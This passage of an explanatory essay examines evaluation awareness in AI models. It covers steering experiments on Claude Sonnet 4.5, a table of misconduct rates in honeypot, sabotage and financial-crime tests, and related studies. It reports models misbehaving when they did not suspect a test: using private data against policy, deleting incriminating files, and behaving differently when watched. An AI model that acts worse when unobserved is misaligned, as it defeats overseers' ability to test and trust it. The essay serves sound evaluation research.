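| Honeypots (invented chances to misbehave unseen) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering away from ten random directions of the same strength as the autoencoder directions produced no misconduct. It also reduced talk of testing, but by less than steering away from the autoencoder directions did. This comparison is the best evidence that the effect comes from what the directions represent and not from the disturbance itself. The 8–9% misconduct rate is the highest of 14 results on 100 prompts, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Most directions gave rates between 0% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about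 11% of the honeypots without any steering.

### A hidden disposition or a damaged model?

Misconduct by the steered Sonnet 4.5 would be weak evidence about the intact model if steering merely made it less competent. Some transcripts are evidence against that explanation. In one, Anthropic suppressed a direction labelled "fake or suspicious content", and the model used private data for training while writing that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy", so it was evidently still keeping track of the rule. In a different transcript, however, the model deleted incriminating files without any reasoning about whether it should, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may have degraded its thinking. Strong steering can do damage, as Heidari and colleagues found when one Qwen model returned empty replies at some strengths.

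The suppressed directions may also represent more than awareness of a test. A model that cannot represent "fake or suspicious content" should be easier to fool. In Anthropic's longer audits, the added misconduct was mainly going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing the model's own goals, as one would expect from a gullible model. Anthropic raises the same possibility for Opus 4.6, where suppressing one of four awareness directions moderately increased misconduct in audits, while the other three and the random controls had much smaller effects. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too.

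Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the steered model also gets worse at spotting genuine scams. If it does, the experiment has removed caution that the deployed model would still have. Another way is to make the scenario more realistic without changing the activations. If misconduct rises by a similar amount, damage from steering cannot be the reason.

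Researchers can also try suppression on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in evaluations than in deployment. They first trained it on documents describing this habit, then rewarded the habit in evaluation settings. Steering made the model write code in evaluations as it would in deployment. The researchers had built the steering direction from the original model, so it could not simply have encoded the new habit. This is good evidence that suppression can recover behaviour that a test conceals. But the habit was harmless, and the recovered behaviour was leaving out optional hints, which steering could more easily cause by accident than it could a blackmail attempt.

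Studies of other models do not find that suppressing awareness always brings out worse behaviour:

- In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), it did not increase self-preservation scores in either of the two models tested.
- Nayan and colleagues found the opposite of the usual pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering towards "evaluation" made harmful requests more likely to succeed, and steering towards "deployment" made them less likely, by up to 7.5 percentage points.
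- *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests how awareness could make behaviour worse, if a model misbehaves because it takes that to be what researchers hope to see. In one open OpenAI model, steering along directions related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as directions related to scheming did.

Given the random controls and the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5's misbehavior more likely reflects a real disposition than damage to the model. The model seems willing to misbehave in a small share of extreme situations when it does not suspect a test. The 7% figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so, because nobody knows how much ordinary caution the researchers removed along with the suspicion.

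### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of its tests. Let *m*₁ be its rate of misconduct when it recognises a test and *m*₀ the rate when it does not. The test then measures a mixture:

$$\text{measured rate} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

In an invented example, a model recognises 97% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 7% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.03 × 0.07, or 0.21%, so there is more than a two-in-three chance that 180 runs would show none. Running the same test more often helps little, because nearly every run measures how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

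*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's behaviour might depend on signs of a test. The model may have learned quirks of test prompts without any purpose, which is an ordinary failure to generalise. Or it may use the signs to pursue different aims in different settings, in which case a finite set of tests it can recognise cannot establish how it behaves elsewhere. The same formula describes both cases, but only in the second does the model have a reason to get better at recognising tests.

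Evaluators have already declined to report some results for this reason. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and similar scenarios because the model often stated that they were tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model on the same grounds. Both decisions relied on what the models wrote, and that evidence would be missing if a model recognised a test without saying so.

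A clear internal signal can help evaluators detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, and therefore which runs that recognition has weakened. But an evaluator who keeps only the runs with a weak signal will be left with the scenarios that looked most ordinary, which may also be the least tempting. Telling the model that it is not being evaluated can work better than steering, as it did in the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark suspected tests. Telling that model it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A model may also learn to discount such statements if they mostly occur in tests.

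Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be worse than doing nothing. After such training, Donnelly and colleagues' model still behaved differently when the prompt announced an evaluation. A developer who also trained against the internal signal could end up with the same behaviour and no way to tell which results it had affected.
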